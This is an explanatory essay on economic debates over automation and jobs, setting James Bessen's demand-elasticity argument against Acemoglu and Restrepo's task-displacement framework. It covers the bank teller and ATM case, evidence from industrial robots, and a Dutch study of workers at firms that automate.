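# Criticisms of James Bessen's optimism about automation, and his replies

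## Bessen's argument: why automation can add jobs

Automation is the use of machines to do work that people did before. Economists have disagreed about its effect on employment since the Industrial Revolution. A machine reduces the labor a task requires, but it also makes the product cheaper, so people may buy more of it. The dispute revived in 2013, when Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47 percent of US employment was in occupations at high risk of automation within a decade or so.

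James Bessen, a former software entrepreneur who became an economist at Boston University School of Law, thinks forecasts of this kind are wrong about how machines affect jobs. He wrote *Learning by Doing* (2015), a book on innovation, skills and wages. Despite his reputation as an optimist, he made a guarded claim in *Automation and Jobs* (2019), writing that automation might not cause mass unemployment but "may well require workers to make disruptive transitions to new industries". In a column for the economics site VoxEU the same year, he was blunter and called the fear of mass unemployment misplaced. In both, he expects some industries to shed workers while others hire, and he thinks the harm comes from having to move between them.

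### The demand model

Bessen (2018), in *AI and Jobs*, explains the reasoning behind the claim with three equations, using cloth as an example. If a textile industry employs L workers who each make A yards, its output is q = A·L. Competition between mills pushes the price of a yard down to the cost of the labor in it, so p = w/A, where w is the wage. At that price buyers want D(p) yards, and the mills hire just enough people to weave them, so L = D(p)/A.

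A better loom raises A, so each yard needs less labor, which cuts jobs. Each yard also costs less, so people buy more cloth, which adds jobs. The net effect depends on the price elasticity of demand, written ε, which is the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one percent. If productivity rises by one percent, the price falls by one percent, sales grow by ε percent, and every yard takes one percent less labor. Employment therefore changes by ε − 1 percent. It grows when demand is elastic (ε above 1) and shrinks when demand is inelastic (ε below 1).

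If a machine doubles productivity and the price halves as a result, the effect on employment depends on the elasticity of demand. With an elasticity of 1.5, sales grow by a factor of 2 to the power 1.5, or about 2.83. Each yard takes half as much labor, so employment rises by about 41 percent. With an elasticity of 0.5, sales grow by a factor of only 1.41, and employment falls by about 29 percent.

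In Bessen's model, the elasticity of demand determines whether automation raises or lowers employment, and the speed of technical change determines only how fast employment changes. Faster automation therefore leads to faster hiring where demand is elastic, so fast technical change is not in itself bad for jobs. Writers such as Martin Ford, who wrote *Rise of the Robots*, have argued instead that AI will cause unemployment because it improves so quickly.

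Bessen's argument depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that firms face competition. Without it, a firm can keep its savings as profit instead of cutting its price, and the extra sales don't follow. The second is that machines make each worker more productive without removing people from the process. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, Bessen's most prominent critics, start instead from the labor that machines displace when they take over a task.

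### Why jobs rise and then fall

Bessen built the model to explain why the American cotton textile, steel and car industries added workers for decades while output per worker rose, and then shed them. In 1958, mills weaving broad cloth employed more than 300,000 production workers and the steel industry more than 500,000. By 2011, the figures were 16,000 and 100,000. Trade accounts for part of the loss, but Bessen attributes most of the decline since the 1950s to technology and changing demand.

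Employment in textiles and steel grew for decades and then fell because demand no longer grew faster than productivity. The pace of automation cannot explain the change, since productivity grew at similar rates in both periods. During the 19th century, output per worker in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold while consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so the industry needed more than three times as much labor. In the later 20th century, productivity kept rising but consumption barely rose.

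To explain the change, Bessen draws on Jules Dupuit, a French engineer who observed in 1844 that people put the same good to many uses and value each use differently. In the early 19th century, an adult typically owned one set of clothes, so when cloth became cheaper, many people bought a second. By the middle of the 20th century, closets were full, and when prices fell further, people bought only a little more fabric for curtains and upholstery. This stage, when buyers have most of what they want of a product and further price cuts add few sales, is called demand satiation.

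A hypothetical example shows how satiation makes jobs rise and then fall as the price drops. Suppose the possible uses of cloth range evenly in value from nothing to $10 a yard, and people buy cloth for every use worth more than the price. At $8 they buy for 20 percent of the uses, at $5 for 50 percent and at $2 for 80 percent. With a steady wage, the labor in a yard is proportional to its price, so the share of uses times the price gives an index of employment, which is 160 at $8, 250 at $5 and 160 again at $2. Jobs grow by more than half as the price falls to $5, then return to their original level as it falls to $2. The elasticity of demand is 4 at $8, exactly 1 at $5 and 0.25 at $2. Bessen proves that for several common distributions of value (normal, lognormal, exponential and uniform), demand is elastic above some price and inelastic below it.

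He then fitted a lognormal version to long runs of consumption data. The table gives his elasticities, and the last two columns apply the ε − 1 rule to them, holding incomes constant.

| Industry | Early elasticity | Late elasticity | Effect of a 1% productivity gain on jobs, early | Same, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) | +1.13% | −0.98% |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) | +2.49% | −0.84% |
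| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) | +5.77% | −0.85% |

The curves account for at least 98 percent of the variation in consumption per person. This close fit is weaker evidence than it seems, because prices and consumption both trended for a century or more, and a lognormal curve makes elasticity fall as the price falls, whatever the product. The data could show when each industry's elasticity fell below 1, and whether the employment implied by the curves matched actual employment. It matched over long stretches, with large misses during the Great Depression, in wartime vehicle production, and after foreign competition hit steel (from 1982) and textiles (from 1995).

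Other economists had explained the decline of manufacturing by rising incomes, since richer households spend a smaller share of their budget on necessities. Bessen objects that incomes grew far less than productivity. Between 1810 and 2011, US income per head rose thirtyfold, while output per hour in cotton textiles rose more than eight hundredfold, causing the price of cloth to collapse. He also notes that consumption took off after particular inventions (the power loom in 1814, the Bessemer steel process in 1856, Ford's assembly line in 1913), which fits an explanation based on prices better than one based on gradually rising incomes. His model lets income affect demand, but he thinks price mattered more.

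This argument does not show how elastic demand will be for the products of AI, and Bessen writes that there is "no guarantee" of markets like those for cloth, steel and cars. He expects hiring where AI meets large unmet needs, and job losses in industries where demand is already satiated. He limits the analysis to the 10 or 20 years after 2018. After that, markets such as finance and health care may also become satiated, and AI may replace whole occupations, in which case demand for the product would no longer help the people who used to make it.

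Even within that period, the argument has a gap. The model describes one industry at a time, so it can rule out mass unemployment only if enough industries are still in their elastic phase or new ones will appear, and the model can't establish either. Bessen relies on historical evidence for this. In *Toil and Technology*, Bessen (2015) compared the major occupational groups in the United States over the three decades after the personal computer arrived. Only manufacturing lost jobs on balance, about 5 million, and growth elsewhere made up the loss.

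### Partial and complete automation

The argument so far depends on people still doing some of the work. Under partial automation, machines take over some of an occupation's tasks and people do the rest. Under complete automation, machines take over all of them, and production no longer needs people in that occupation. The economic difference between automating nearly all of the work and automating all of it is very large. During the 19th century, machines eliminated 98 percent of the labor needed to weave a yard of cloth. After a change like that, a fiftyfold increase in cloth sales is enough to keep every weaver employed, and the number of weavers in fact grew. If machines had eliminated all of the labor, no increase in sales could have kept weavers employed.

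So it matters how common complete automation is, and Bessen argues that it hardly ever happens. His *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (2016) traces the 271 detailed occupations in the 1950 US census to 2010, following those that the Census Bureau had renamed or merged into broader categories. Most still existed in some form, and he attributed only one disappearance, that of elevator operators, largely to automation. He made a similar point against Frey and Osborne, who in 2013 had classed 37 occupations, including accountants and bank loan officers, as fully automatable with existing technology. Three years later, none of the 37 had been fully automated.

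Journalists widely repeated the count of one occupation lost to automation, but it depends heavily on how Bessen classifies the other lost occupations. Boardinghouse keepers disappeared because people stopped wanting boardinghouses. Telegraph operators disappeared because newer technology made the telegraph obsolete, which he does not count as automation. Fox News' *Machines have only completely stolen one US occupation since 1950* gave the full tally: 32 occupations lost to falling demand, five to technological obsolescence and one to automation. Adding the last two groups gives six occupations lost to new technology of any kind. Some of the 32 may belong in that total as well, since demand for a service often falls because a new product has replaced it. Bessen's own example of obsolescence is the car, which eliminated jobs in the horse trades.

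Six out of 271 is only about 2 percent, so the recount does not overturn Bessen's finding that extinction is rare. But survival is a lenient test, because an occupation that has lost nine-tenths of its workers still counts as surviving. Bessen describes two cases of one occupation substituting for another. Typesetters lost most of their work when desktop publishing software let graphic designers lay out pages themselves, and receptionists took over much of the work of telephone operators.

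The model gives a reason to distinguish automation from obsolescence. Automation raises A, the output of each worker, which lowers the price and may bring in more customers. Obsolescence shrinks D, the demand itself, and no price effect offsets the loss. An economist has good reason to keep the two separate, but a telegraph operator in 1955 had less reason to, as does anyone using the count to judge whether AI could end an occupation.

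Bessen also has broader evidence on jobs that computers changed but did not eliminate. In US data from 1980 to 2013, he found that average computer use in an occupation was associated with about 1.7 percent faster growth a year. Occupations grew more slowly when other workers in the same industry used computers heavily, which left a small net gain of 0.45 percent a year. These are correlations, and growing occupations may simply attract more computers. The findings fit his view that work moves between occupations, mostly toward better-paid ones. Computer use was also associated with wider pay gaps within occupations, because only some workers learned the new skills.

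### Bank tellers and cash machines

The bank teller is the example that made Bessen's argument famous. The first automated teller machine in an American bank began operating in 1969, and the country had about 100,000 of them by 1990 and about 400,000 by 2015. The machines took over tellers' most common tasks, dispensing cash and accepting deposits. In 2011 President Barack Obama cited them as an example of businesses getting by with fewer workers.

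Bessen collected employment figures for bank tellers and found no collapse. Between 1988 and 2004, the number of tellers in an average urban branch fell from 20 to 13. That made branches cheaper to run, and banks competing for customers opened more of them, increasing the number of urban branches by 43 percent. Tellers also handled less cash and spent more time serving customers whose needs a machine could not meet, especially small businesses, and selling them other services. The University of Michigan's Ford School reports in *Automated Teller Machine (ATM)* that the number of teller jobs grew from just under 300,000 in 1970 to about 600,000 by 2010.

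By Bessen's figures, each city branch came to employ 65 percent as many tellers as before, while the number of branches grew 43 percent. Together, these changes would leave 93 percent of the original number of tellers. Banks would have needed 54 percent more branches to keep the number of tellers unchanged. On these figures, the new branches made up for most but not all of the labor saved in cities, and the growth in the national total must have had other sources too.

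One of those sources was deregulation. Timothy Taylor, the economist who writes the blog Conversable Economist, pointed out in *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers* (2015) that many states relaxed their limits on branches in the 1980s and 1990s, just as cash machines were spreading. In a passage that Joe Carter quotes in Religion & Liberty Online's *ATMs, bank tellers, and the automation paradox*, Bessen himself says that banks wanted more branches "in part because of deregulation", and also for ordinary marketing reasons. But he never separates the two influences, and how much each contributed affects what the case can prove. If looser rules produced, say, half of the new urban branches, cash machines alone would have cut urban teller jobs by about a fifth.

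A more damaging objection came from the writer David Oks in March 2026. In *Why ATMs didn't kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did*, Oks accepts that teller jobs survived the cash machine but argues that mobile banking later eliminated them. Cash machines took over tasks within a system built around branches, while phones let customers bank without a branch.

Official statistics support Oks's numbers. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (2012), in its profile *Tellers*, counted 560,000 teller jobs in 2010. The current edition of that profile, dated August 2026, lists 339,200 for 2025, a fall of 39 percent, and projects 294,500 for 2035. A separate series on FRED, the St. Louis Federal Reserve's data service, *Employed full time*, shows that the number of full-time tellers fell from 332,000 in 2010 to 164,000 in 2022, then rose slightly to 183,000 by 2025. The Bureau attributes the earlier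 growth to the spread of branches, and the decline to online banking and to machines that let each branch operate with fewer staff.

The trend in teller jobs was easy to misjudge. In 2016 Bessen wrote that full-time-equivalent teller jobs had grown 2.0 percent a year since 2000. The FRED series, which comes from a different survey, shows nearly the same rate for 2000 to 2010, but by 2016 it had fallen to 235,000, below its 2000 level. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also misjudged the trend. An earlier edition of its *Tellers* forecast that jobs would grow from 608,000 in 2006 to 689,000 in 2016, but the Bureau's later projections imply that the true 2016 figure was about 504,000.

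Bessen does not appear to have published a reply to Oks, but one can be inferred from his framework. In the 2016 paper he discusses airline check-in kiosks, which hand the ticket agent's work to the traveler, and says "this is not an example of automation". He argues that this kind of self-service changes who does the work without necessarily reducing it, and gives no particular reason to expect large job losses overall. Mobile banking looks much the same, since the customer photographs the check that a teller used to take. Bessen could therefore argue that the phone made the branch obsolete, as newer technology had done to the telegraph, and that the cash machine remains a sound example of partial automation that did not destroy an occupation.

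That reply would be consistent, but it would make Bessen's argument less reassuring. If "automation" excludes technologies that make a service unnecessary, his argument covers fewer of the ways a worker can lose a job to a machine. The Bureau lists online and mobile banking under "automation technology", and most people worried about their jobs would do the same.

Bessen also says in a footnote to *AI and Jobs* that his analysis holds only if a product has no close substitutes or if their prices change relatively little. In the teller example, bank branches roughly met this condition in 1995, but they stopped meeting it once customers could bank from a phone at almost no cost.

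Satiated demand may also have contributed, which would be the kind of decline Bessen predicts. In 2012 the Bureau already expected branch growth to slow because some areas had "an abundance of banks", and the number of tellers had started to fall between 2006 and 2010, before most Americans owned a smartphone. But the financial crisis happened in the same years, so the timing doesn't show how much of the loss smartphones caused.

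## Acemoglu and Restrepo: why higher demand may not save jobs

In Bessen's model, a better machine makes each worker more productive, and people go on doing all the work. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, and Pascual Restrepo, then at Boston University, think this misdescribes automation. A welding robot takes over the welding rather than making welders faster. Cheaper products may still bring in more revenue, but a smaller share of it may reach workers.

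### The task framework

*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) describes production as a range of tasks. Making a shirt, for example, takes design, spinning, weaving, dyeing, accounting and sales, and a firm gives each task either to people or to capital (machines and software). The model ranks the tasks from N − 1 to N, in increasing order of how well people do them relative to machines. Machines do every task below a threshold I, and people do the rest. Automation raises I, while the invention of new tasks for people raises N.

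In the simplest version of the model, the labor share (the part of an industry's income that goes to workers) equals N − I. Suppose N is 1 and I is 0.4, so people do 60 percent of the tasks and receive 60 percent of the income. If machines take over another tenth of the tasks, I rises to 0.5 and the labor share falls to 50 percent. If new tasks then raise N to 1.1, the labor share returns to 60 percent. In the general version, wages and the cost of capital also affect the share, but automation always lowers it and new tasks always raise it.

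An industry's wage bill, its total spending on labor, is its value added multiplied by its labor share. When machines take over tasks, demand for labor falls and so does the labor share, which is called the displacement effect. Automation also cuts costs, which raises output and value added, so firms need more people for the remaining tasks. This is the productivity effect, and it can be larger or smaller than the displacement effect. New tasks also increase demand for labor through the reinstatement effect, which in this model always helps workers.

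Automation in one industry can also shift spending toward other industries that use more labor or less. American farming shows these effects. Between about 1850 and 1870, as horse-powered reapers and harvesters spread, the labor share in agriculture fell from 33 to 17 percent. Total demand for labor still grew because activity moved into industry, where the labor share was higher. The labor share in industry also rose, from 47 percent in 1850 to 55 percent by 1890, which Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute to new kinds of factory and office work. They argue that without those new tasks, cheaper grain would not have been enough to keep demand for labor growing.

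### So-so automation

The productivity effect depends on how much a firm saves by using a machine. Suppose a task costs $20 in wages. A machine that does it for $19 displaces the same worker as one that does it for $5, but saves only $1 instead of $15. A saving that small hardly lowers prices or raises output, so it creates little new demand for other workers. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such technology "so-so" and worry about it more than they do about brilliant machines. Their example is automated customer service, which replaced human representatives but is generally thought to be poor and probably raised productivity very little.

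The same machine also saves more money where workers are scarce and expensive. Acemoglu and Restrepo suggest this is one reason automation appears to have been better for workers in Germany, Japan and South Korea, whose workforces are aging quickly, than in the United States.

One reason firms may buy machines that save so little is that the US tax code subsidizes equipment, through credits and accelerated write-offs, while taxing payrolls. A machine can therefore pay for itself after tax even if it is no cheaper than a worker before tax. Acemoglu and Restrepo also blame enthusiasm for automation for its own sake, and mention Tesla's attempt to automate everything, which proved very costly.

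### Where the two models part

In *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, the published version of his 2018 paper, Bessen (2019) describes his model as one of "labor-augmenting" technical change. He sets complete automation aside because his census study found it to be rare. But that study counted occupations, while Acemoglu and Restrepo count tasks. Bessen treats a cash machine as partly automating the teller's occupation. In the task framework, the machine completely automates one of the teller's tasks, dispensing money, and displaces labor even though the occupation survives. The fact that few occupations have disappeared therefore does not show that displacement is rare.

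The difference affects who receives the revenue. Multiplying Bessen's equations for output (q = A·L) and price (p = w/A) gives p·q = w·L, so workers receive all the revenue, whatever happens to technology. No task passes to capital, and employment grows whenever revenue grows faster than wages. This is a reasonable simplification for studying demand, but it excludes by assumption the loss that Acemoglu and Restrepo try to measure.

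Suppose automation cuts a product's price by 20 percent and the elasticity of demand is 1.5. Sales rise by about 40 percent and revenue by about 12 percent. If the wage and the labor share stay the same, employment also rises by about 12 percent, as Bessen would predict. But if the labor share drops from 0.6 to 0.5 and the wage stays the same, the wage bill and employment both fall by about 7 percent (1.12 × 0.5/0.6 ≈ 0.93), even though demand is elastic. Keeping employment steady at the lower labor share would require an elasticity of about 1.8.

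Acemoglu does not deny that demand matters. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, write that hiring in an automating industry "will depend on the demand elasticity for their product". The disagreement is over how elastic demand has to be. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, give a condition in a footnote. An industry that adopts robots loses jobs relative to other industries if the elasticity is below

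1 + (1 − πs) / (απs).

π is the fraction of a task's cost that a robot saves, s is labor's share of the cost of production tasks, and α is the weight of those tasks in production, as opposed to buildings and other capital. The elasticity in the formula measures how readily buyers substitute one industry's product for another's. For a small industry, it is close to the price elasticity of demand. The table applies the formula to a hypothetical industry that is only beginning to automate (s = 1) and where α is two-thirds.

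| Saving from using a robot | Elasticity above which jobs grow |
|---|---|
| 10% | 14.5 |
| 30% | 4.5 |
| 60% | 2.0 |
| 100% | 1.0 |

Bessen's threshold of 1 appears in the last row, where the machine costs nothing. His rule is therefore a limiting case of theirs, and a good approximation when machines are extremely cheap compared with the labor they replace. At a saving of 30 percent, his early elasticities for cotton (2.13) and steel (3.49) would have been too low to add jobs, and only the one for cars (6.77) would have been high enough. To add jobs, so-so automation would need an elasticity that few products are likely to have.

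### Evidence from industrial robots

*Robots and Jobs* tests the theory on industrial robots, programmable machines that weld, paint, assemble and pack without an operator. Between 1993 and 2007, the United States gained about one robot per thousand workers. The car industry uses more of them than any other industry.

Comparing areas that have many robots with areas that have few would be misleading, because the reasons firms buy robots or hold off could also affect jobs directly. A carmaker might buy robots because its unions had pushed up wages, or hold off because of a local recession. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore estimated each area's exposure to robots from European robot adoption and the area's employment in 1970, neither of which local conditions in the 1990s could have changed. They first measured how many robots per thousand workers each of 19 industries had added in Denmark,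 Finland, France, Italy and Sweden, which were ahead of the United States in robotics, and adjusted for the growth of each industry's output. They then weighted those figures by each industry's share of local employment in 1970. If a fifth of an area's workers were in an industry that added ten robots per thousand workers, and the rest were in industries that added none, the area's exposure would be two.

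Acemoglu and Restrepo measured exposure to robots in 722 commuting zones, areas within which most people both live and work, and compared it with changes in employment and wages from 1990 to 2007. One more robot per thousand workers lowered a zone's employment-to-population ratio by 0.39 percentage points, or about six jobs per robot, and its wages by 0.77 percent, relative to a zone with no exposure. Some of the lost jobs were in construction, retail and personal services, where businesses lost customers as local incomes fell.

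A comparison between zones misses benefits that reach the whole country, such as cheaper cars. Acemoglu and Restrepo used a model of trade between zones to include these benefits, which roughly halved the losses. Nationally, one more robot per thousand workers lowered the employment-to-population ratio by about 0.2 percentage points, or 3.3 jobs per robot, and wages by about 0.42 percent. These national figures are less certain than the local ones because they depend on the trade model's assumptions.

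The local result survived several checks. The most exposed zones had followed a similar path to other zones between 1970 and 1990, before robots spread. Leaving out the most exposed 1 percent of zones made the estimated effect on employment slightly larger. Acemoglu and Restrepo also found no loss of jobs or wages from other information technology or from investment in general. This agrees with Bessen's finding that occupations using computers did not shrink on average. The study is therefore evidence that robots in particular reduce jobs and wages.

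The estimated national fall of 0.2 percentage points means two fewer people in work for every thousand in the population, which is compatible with Bessen's claim that automation will not cause mass unemployment. The fall was much larger in parts of the industrial Midwest, where exposure was many times the national average, and this regional unevenness resembles the disruption he expects.

The results for whole industries are harder to reconcile with Bessen's model. Industries that added more robots increased their value added while their employment fell relative to other industries, which could be the late phase that Bessen describes. But the labor share also fell, by about 0.8 percentage points for each extra robot per thousand workers, and in his model it cannot fall. Manufacturing added about seven robots per thousand workers on average, which implies a drop of 5.6 points. Subtracting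 that from the labor share of 0.6 in the earlier example would reduce the 12 percent gain in employment to about 1 percent. These are correlations across only 19 industries, and Acemoglu and Restrepo treat them mostly as descriptive.

### The American economy from 1947 to 2017

Robots are a small part of automation. To estimate the effect of all automation, *Automation and New Tasks* breaks down growth in the US private-sector wage bill per person since the Second World War.

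No statistical agency records which tasks have passed from people to machines, so Acemoglu and Restrepo infer these shifts from labor shares. For each industry, they work out how much changes in wages and the cost of capital should have moved the labor share, and they attribute the rest of the movement to a change in tasks. They count an unexplained fall over five years as displacement and an unexplained rise as reinstatement.

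| Average change per year | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Wage bill per person | +2.5% | +1.33% |
| Productivity effect | +2.4% | +1.54% |
| Displacement effect | −0.48% | −0.70% |
| Reinstatement effect | +0.47% | +0.35% |

In the first period machines took over many tasks, but new tasks made up for nearly all the loss. After 1987 displacement sped up and reinstatement slowed, and the gap between them reduced labor demand by about 10 percent over the thirty years. In manufacturing, displacement alone reduced it by about 30 percent. Shifts of activity between industries did little to offset the decline this time, because the growing service industries had labor shares similar to manufacturing's.

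By the same figures, displacement was not the main reason for the slowdown. Annual growth in the wage bill fell by 1.17 percentage points. Slower productivity growth accounts for 0.86 of those points, or nearly three-quarters, and the worsening balance of tasks for about 0.34. Acemoglu and Restrepo think the two are connected, since so-so automation and a shortage of new tasks would both slow productivity growth, but the breakdown cannot establish this.

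Another weakness of the method is that it counts as displacement any fall in the labor share caused by something it leaves out, such as higher profit margins or employers' greater power to hold down wages. Acemoglu and Restrepo acknowledge this problem, but they support their reading by showing that tasks shifted further against labor in industries with more robots or more routine work, and toward labor in industries with more new job titles.

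In *Is Automation Labor-Displacing*, Autor and Salomons (2018) used four decades of data from many industries and countries and found that automation had not reduced total employment but had reduced labor's share of income, most of all in the 2000s. In the published version, they explain that automating industries did lose jobs and that growth elsewhere made up for those losses, but nothing made up for the fall in labor's share. They measured automation mainly by productivity growth, which has many other causes. Still, their results support Bessen on total employment and Acemoglu and Restrepo on labor's share.

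A smaller share of income for labor can also mean larger pay gaps between workers. In *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in US Wage Inequality* (2022), Acemoglu and Restrepo attributed 50 to 70 percent of the changes in the American wage structure since 1980 to the falling relative wages of groups that had specialized in routine tasks in rapidly automating industries. Their estimate concerns gaps between groups defined by traits such as education, age and sex, whereas Bessen links computers to pay gaps within occupations.

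### Bessen's reply

In his 2019 column for VoxEU, Bessen answered the argument about so-so automation. He argued that if automation destroys jobs because productivity growth is weak, productivity should have grown more slowly when the textile and steel industries were shedding workers than when they were hiring. But it grew at similar rates in both periods.

This is a good answer for textiles and steel, but it rests on output per worker, which is a poor measure of what Acemoglu and Restrepo mean by a productivity effect. Suppose a workshop has ten workers who cost $10 each, and a $45 machine replaces five of them. Output per worker doubles, but total cost falls only from $100 to $95. If the price also falls by 5 percent and the elasticity is 1.5, sales rise by about 8 percent and the workshop needs 5.4 workers instead of ten. In Bessen's model, the same doubling at the same elasticity raised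 employment by 41 percent. Output per worker can therefore grow rapidly even with so-so automation.

Bessen could fairly respond that his industries were nothing like this workshop. Over the long run, the prices of cloth and steel fell roughly in proportion to the rise in output per hour, so the machines must have been far cheaper than the labor they replaced. These industries were close to the last row of the table above, where his rule works well. But their history cannot show that robots or customer-service software belong in the same row.

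He also pointed out that Acemoglu and Restrepo's result on robots was unusual. Graetz and Michaels, who compared industries across countries, and Dauth and colleagues, who studied Germany, found no effect on total employment. Koch and colleagues found that firms adopting robots hired more people, although a firm can grow by taking business from its rivals. These findings are a good reason not to generalize from one country. They are weaker evidence against the theory, because Acemoglu and Restrepo expect the outcome to vary with wages and the supply of workers, and they offer an explanation for Germany's better record. Graetz and Michaels also found that robots reduced the employment of low-skilled workers.

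The two sides are largely explaining different things. Bessen asks why employment in an industry rises for decades and then falls, and he leaves effects on the wider economy to other researchers. Acemoglu and Restrepo ask why demand for labor across the economy has grown so slowly since the late 1980s. The falling labor share needs a different explanation from the decline of textile mills, which hired for a century and then began to shrink as demand for cloth was satiated.

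### Wages, new tasks and AI

Workers also care about more than employment. Acemoglu and Johnson, a fellow MIT economist, study the cotton industry, which provides Bessen's best example, but in Britain. When machines made yarn cheap in the late 18th century, demand for weavers soared and handloom weavers prospered. Then power looms automated weaving too. Cotton became one of Britain's largest industries, yet handloom weavers' real wages fell by more than half between 1806 and 1820. Fewer factory workers replaced them, for less than the weavers had once earned. Bessen accepts that transitions are disruptive, but these weavers suffered while their industry was booming, and Acemoglu and Johnson say that new tasks did not become widespread until after about 1850.

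Acemoglu has a similar fear about AI. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025), he estimated that AI would raise productivity by less than 1 percent over ten years, which would make much of it so-so automation. He relied on early experiments with chatbots, and AI has since improved so much that his estimate is probably too low. A larger productivity gain would strengthen the productivity effect, but it would not by itself create new tasks for people.

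In *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) argue that AI could create new tasks for workers by extending their judgment and helping them learn skills faster, but that companies have too little incentive to develop it that way. They blame, among other things, a "pervasive pro-automation ideology" and propose changes to taxes, antitrust enforcement and the ownership of workers' expertise. Of the five kinds of technology they distinguish, only the kind that creates new tasks is unambiguously good for workers. Labor-augmenting technology, the kind in Bessen's model, does not qualify. One reason, which follows from Bessen's own arithmetic, is that it destroys jobs in an industry whose demand is inelastic.

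The economist Joshua Gans doubts that "pro-worker AI" is a clear enough category to guide anyone. In *wtf is pro worker ai*, he shares the wish for more equal outcomes but complains that the 2026 paper never makes clear what pro-worker AI is. This matters in practice because the same software can help a novice do skilled work and reduce what an expert can charge for it.

Bessen does not appear to have replied to the 2026 paper. His earlier work suggests he would put less weight on steering technology and more on helping workers change jobs. He expects AI to bring new products for unmet needs, and he notes that past forecasts of technological unemployment left out this source of work. These products would probably bring new tasks, so he and Acemoglu may be hoping for much the same thing. Bessen expects markets to supply this new work, while Acemoglu cites the years since 1987 as evidence that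 they may not supply enough.

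## What Bessen found at firms that automate

Even if markets create enough new jobs, the workers who lost the old ones may not get them. Figures for whole industries can't show whether they do, because an industry can keep the same number of jobs while replacing many of the people in them. Bessen therefore followed individual workers, together with Maarten Goos, Wiljan van den Berge and Anna Salomons, three economists in the Netherlands. Their study, *What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?* (2023), found that experienced workers lost about 9 percent of one year's earnings over the five years after their firm invested heavily in automation, mainly because they worked fewer days. Estimates in earlier drafts ranged from 8 to 11 percent, so press reports give different numbers.

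### How the study isolates the effect

Every year, the Dutch statistics office asks firms how much they spend on automation services from outside specialists. The researchers linked the answers of 35,567 firms to government records on about 5 million workers a year. The data cover 2000 to 2016 and every private industry except finance. The survey doesn't record which technology a firm bought. According to companies and suppliers, firms spent the money on things like self-service checkouts, warehouse systems and automated customer service, a much wider range than the industrial robots that Acemoglu and Restrepo studied in the United States.

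Bessen and colleagues reported in a July 2020 draft that the average firm spent about €1,000 per worker a year on automation, but that the spending came in bursts. They call a burst an automation event and define it as a year in which automation's share of a firm's costs is at least three times its average in other years. A firm that usually spends 1 percent of its costs on automation, for example, has an event if it spends 3 percent. If a firm met this threshold more than once, they used the largest jump. About 29 percent of the firms had an event, and most of those had only one.

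The researchers compared firms that automated at different times. Comparing them with firms that had no automation event would be misleading, because the automating firms were growing faster anyway. They matched incumbent workers, who had been at a firm for at least three years before its event, with workers in the same sector and on similar incomes whose firms had an event at least five years later. For example, they compared a worker whose firm automated in 2003 with workers whose firms automated in 2008 or after. If earnings rose by 5 percent in the first group and 8 percent in the second by the fifth year, the estimated effect of automation would be a loss of 3 percentage points.

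This comparison works only if both groups' earnings would have followed the same path without the event. They did follow the same path in the three years before it, although matching workers on income partly guaranteed that. Firms may also automate at the same time as they merge or reorganize, and workers may lose out for those reasons instead. Leaving out firms with mergers, takeovers or restructurings barely changed the result. Leaving out firms that had probably changed managers made the losses somewhat smaller, so new managers may sometimes bring in automation along with other changes that hurt workers.

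### What workers lost

The July 2020 draft put incumbent workers' total loss over five years at 10 percent, or about €4,000 per worker. They lost 1 percent of their annual earnings in the year of the event and slightly more each year after that, reaching 3 percent in the fifth year. Since the annual loss was still growing when the five years ended, automation probably cost these workers more in total than the published 9 percent.

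Workers also became more likely to leave. Among incumbents still at an automating firm in the fifth year, 12.5 percent left during that year, versus 8.8 percent in the comparison group. The researchers could not tell who resigned and who was dismissed. Incumbents' daily pay at automating firms did not clearly change, but over the five years they spent about 13 more days without work. That is less than 4 percent of a year, so time out of work seems to explain only part of a 10 percent loss. Shorter hours may explain some of the rest, but the records include only daily pay, not hours.

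These averages include the many workers who kept their jobs, so they can hide severe losses among the minority who left. Bessen, Goos and colleagues (2020) estimated in *Automation*, a guide for policymakers based on an earlier draft, that automation caused about 2 percent of incumbents to leave in the year of the event and just under 13 percent over five years. If those people bore the entire published loss, they lost an average of roughly 70 percent of a year's pay (9 ÷ 0.13).

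Benefits replaced only about 15 percent of the lost earnings, a surprisingly small share, since Dutch unemployment insurance pays 70 to 75 percent of a worker's previous wage, up to a ceiling, and at the time could last for more than three years. One reason may be that some people retired early or started working for themselves. By the fifth year, about 2 percent of incumbents at automating firms had retired early, versus 1.7 percent in the comparison group.

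The published study found larger losses at small firms and among older and middle-educated workers. Older workers in particular spent longer without a job. In the 2020 draft, people who had joined less than three years before the event lost nothing on average. They may have adapted more easily, or firms may have hired them with the new technology in mind.

The researchers then repeated the analysis for years in which a firm's spending on computers jumped and found no loss of earnings. Bessen had earlier found that American occupations using computers grew slightly faster. If automation displaces experienced workers but computers do not, that growth is weak evidence that automation is harmless.

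### Compared with mass layoffs

Economists who study job loss usually look at mass layoffs, in which a firm dismisses at least 30 percent of its workforce at once. Automation events were much milder, with 2 percent of incumbents leaving in the first year and small numbers leaving gradually after that. Workers who lose their jobs in mass layoffs also tend to earn lower wages for years, even once they find work, but the Dutch study found no clear sign of this after automation.

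The guide also estimates how many people automation displaces across the economy. In a typical year, about 9 percent of incumbent workers were at a firm with an automation event. If just under 13 percent of them eventually left because of it, automation led around 1 percent of incumbents to leave each year. By comparison, about 4 percent of workers in both the Netherlands and the United States lose their jobs each year because their employer is in trouble. The 1 percent estimate is rough because it includes people who chose to leave and misses any displacement at firms that automate steadily and so never have an event.

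### Growing firms and shrinking rivals

In *Firm-Level Automation* (2020), Bessen, Goos and colleagues found that firms that automated increased their employment and revenue faster than other firms did, but that their employment growth slowed markedly around the time they automated. The pattern was similar inside and outside manufacturing. In the July 2020 draft, employment appeared to shrink after firms automated.

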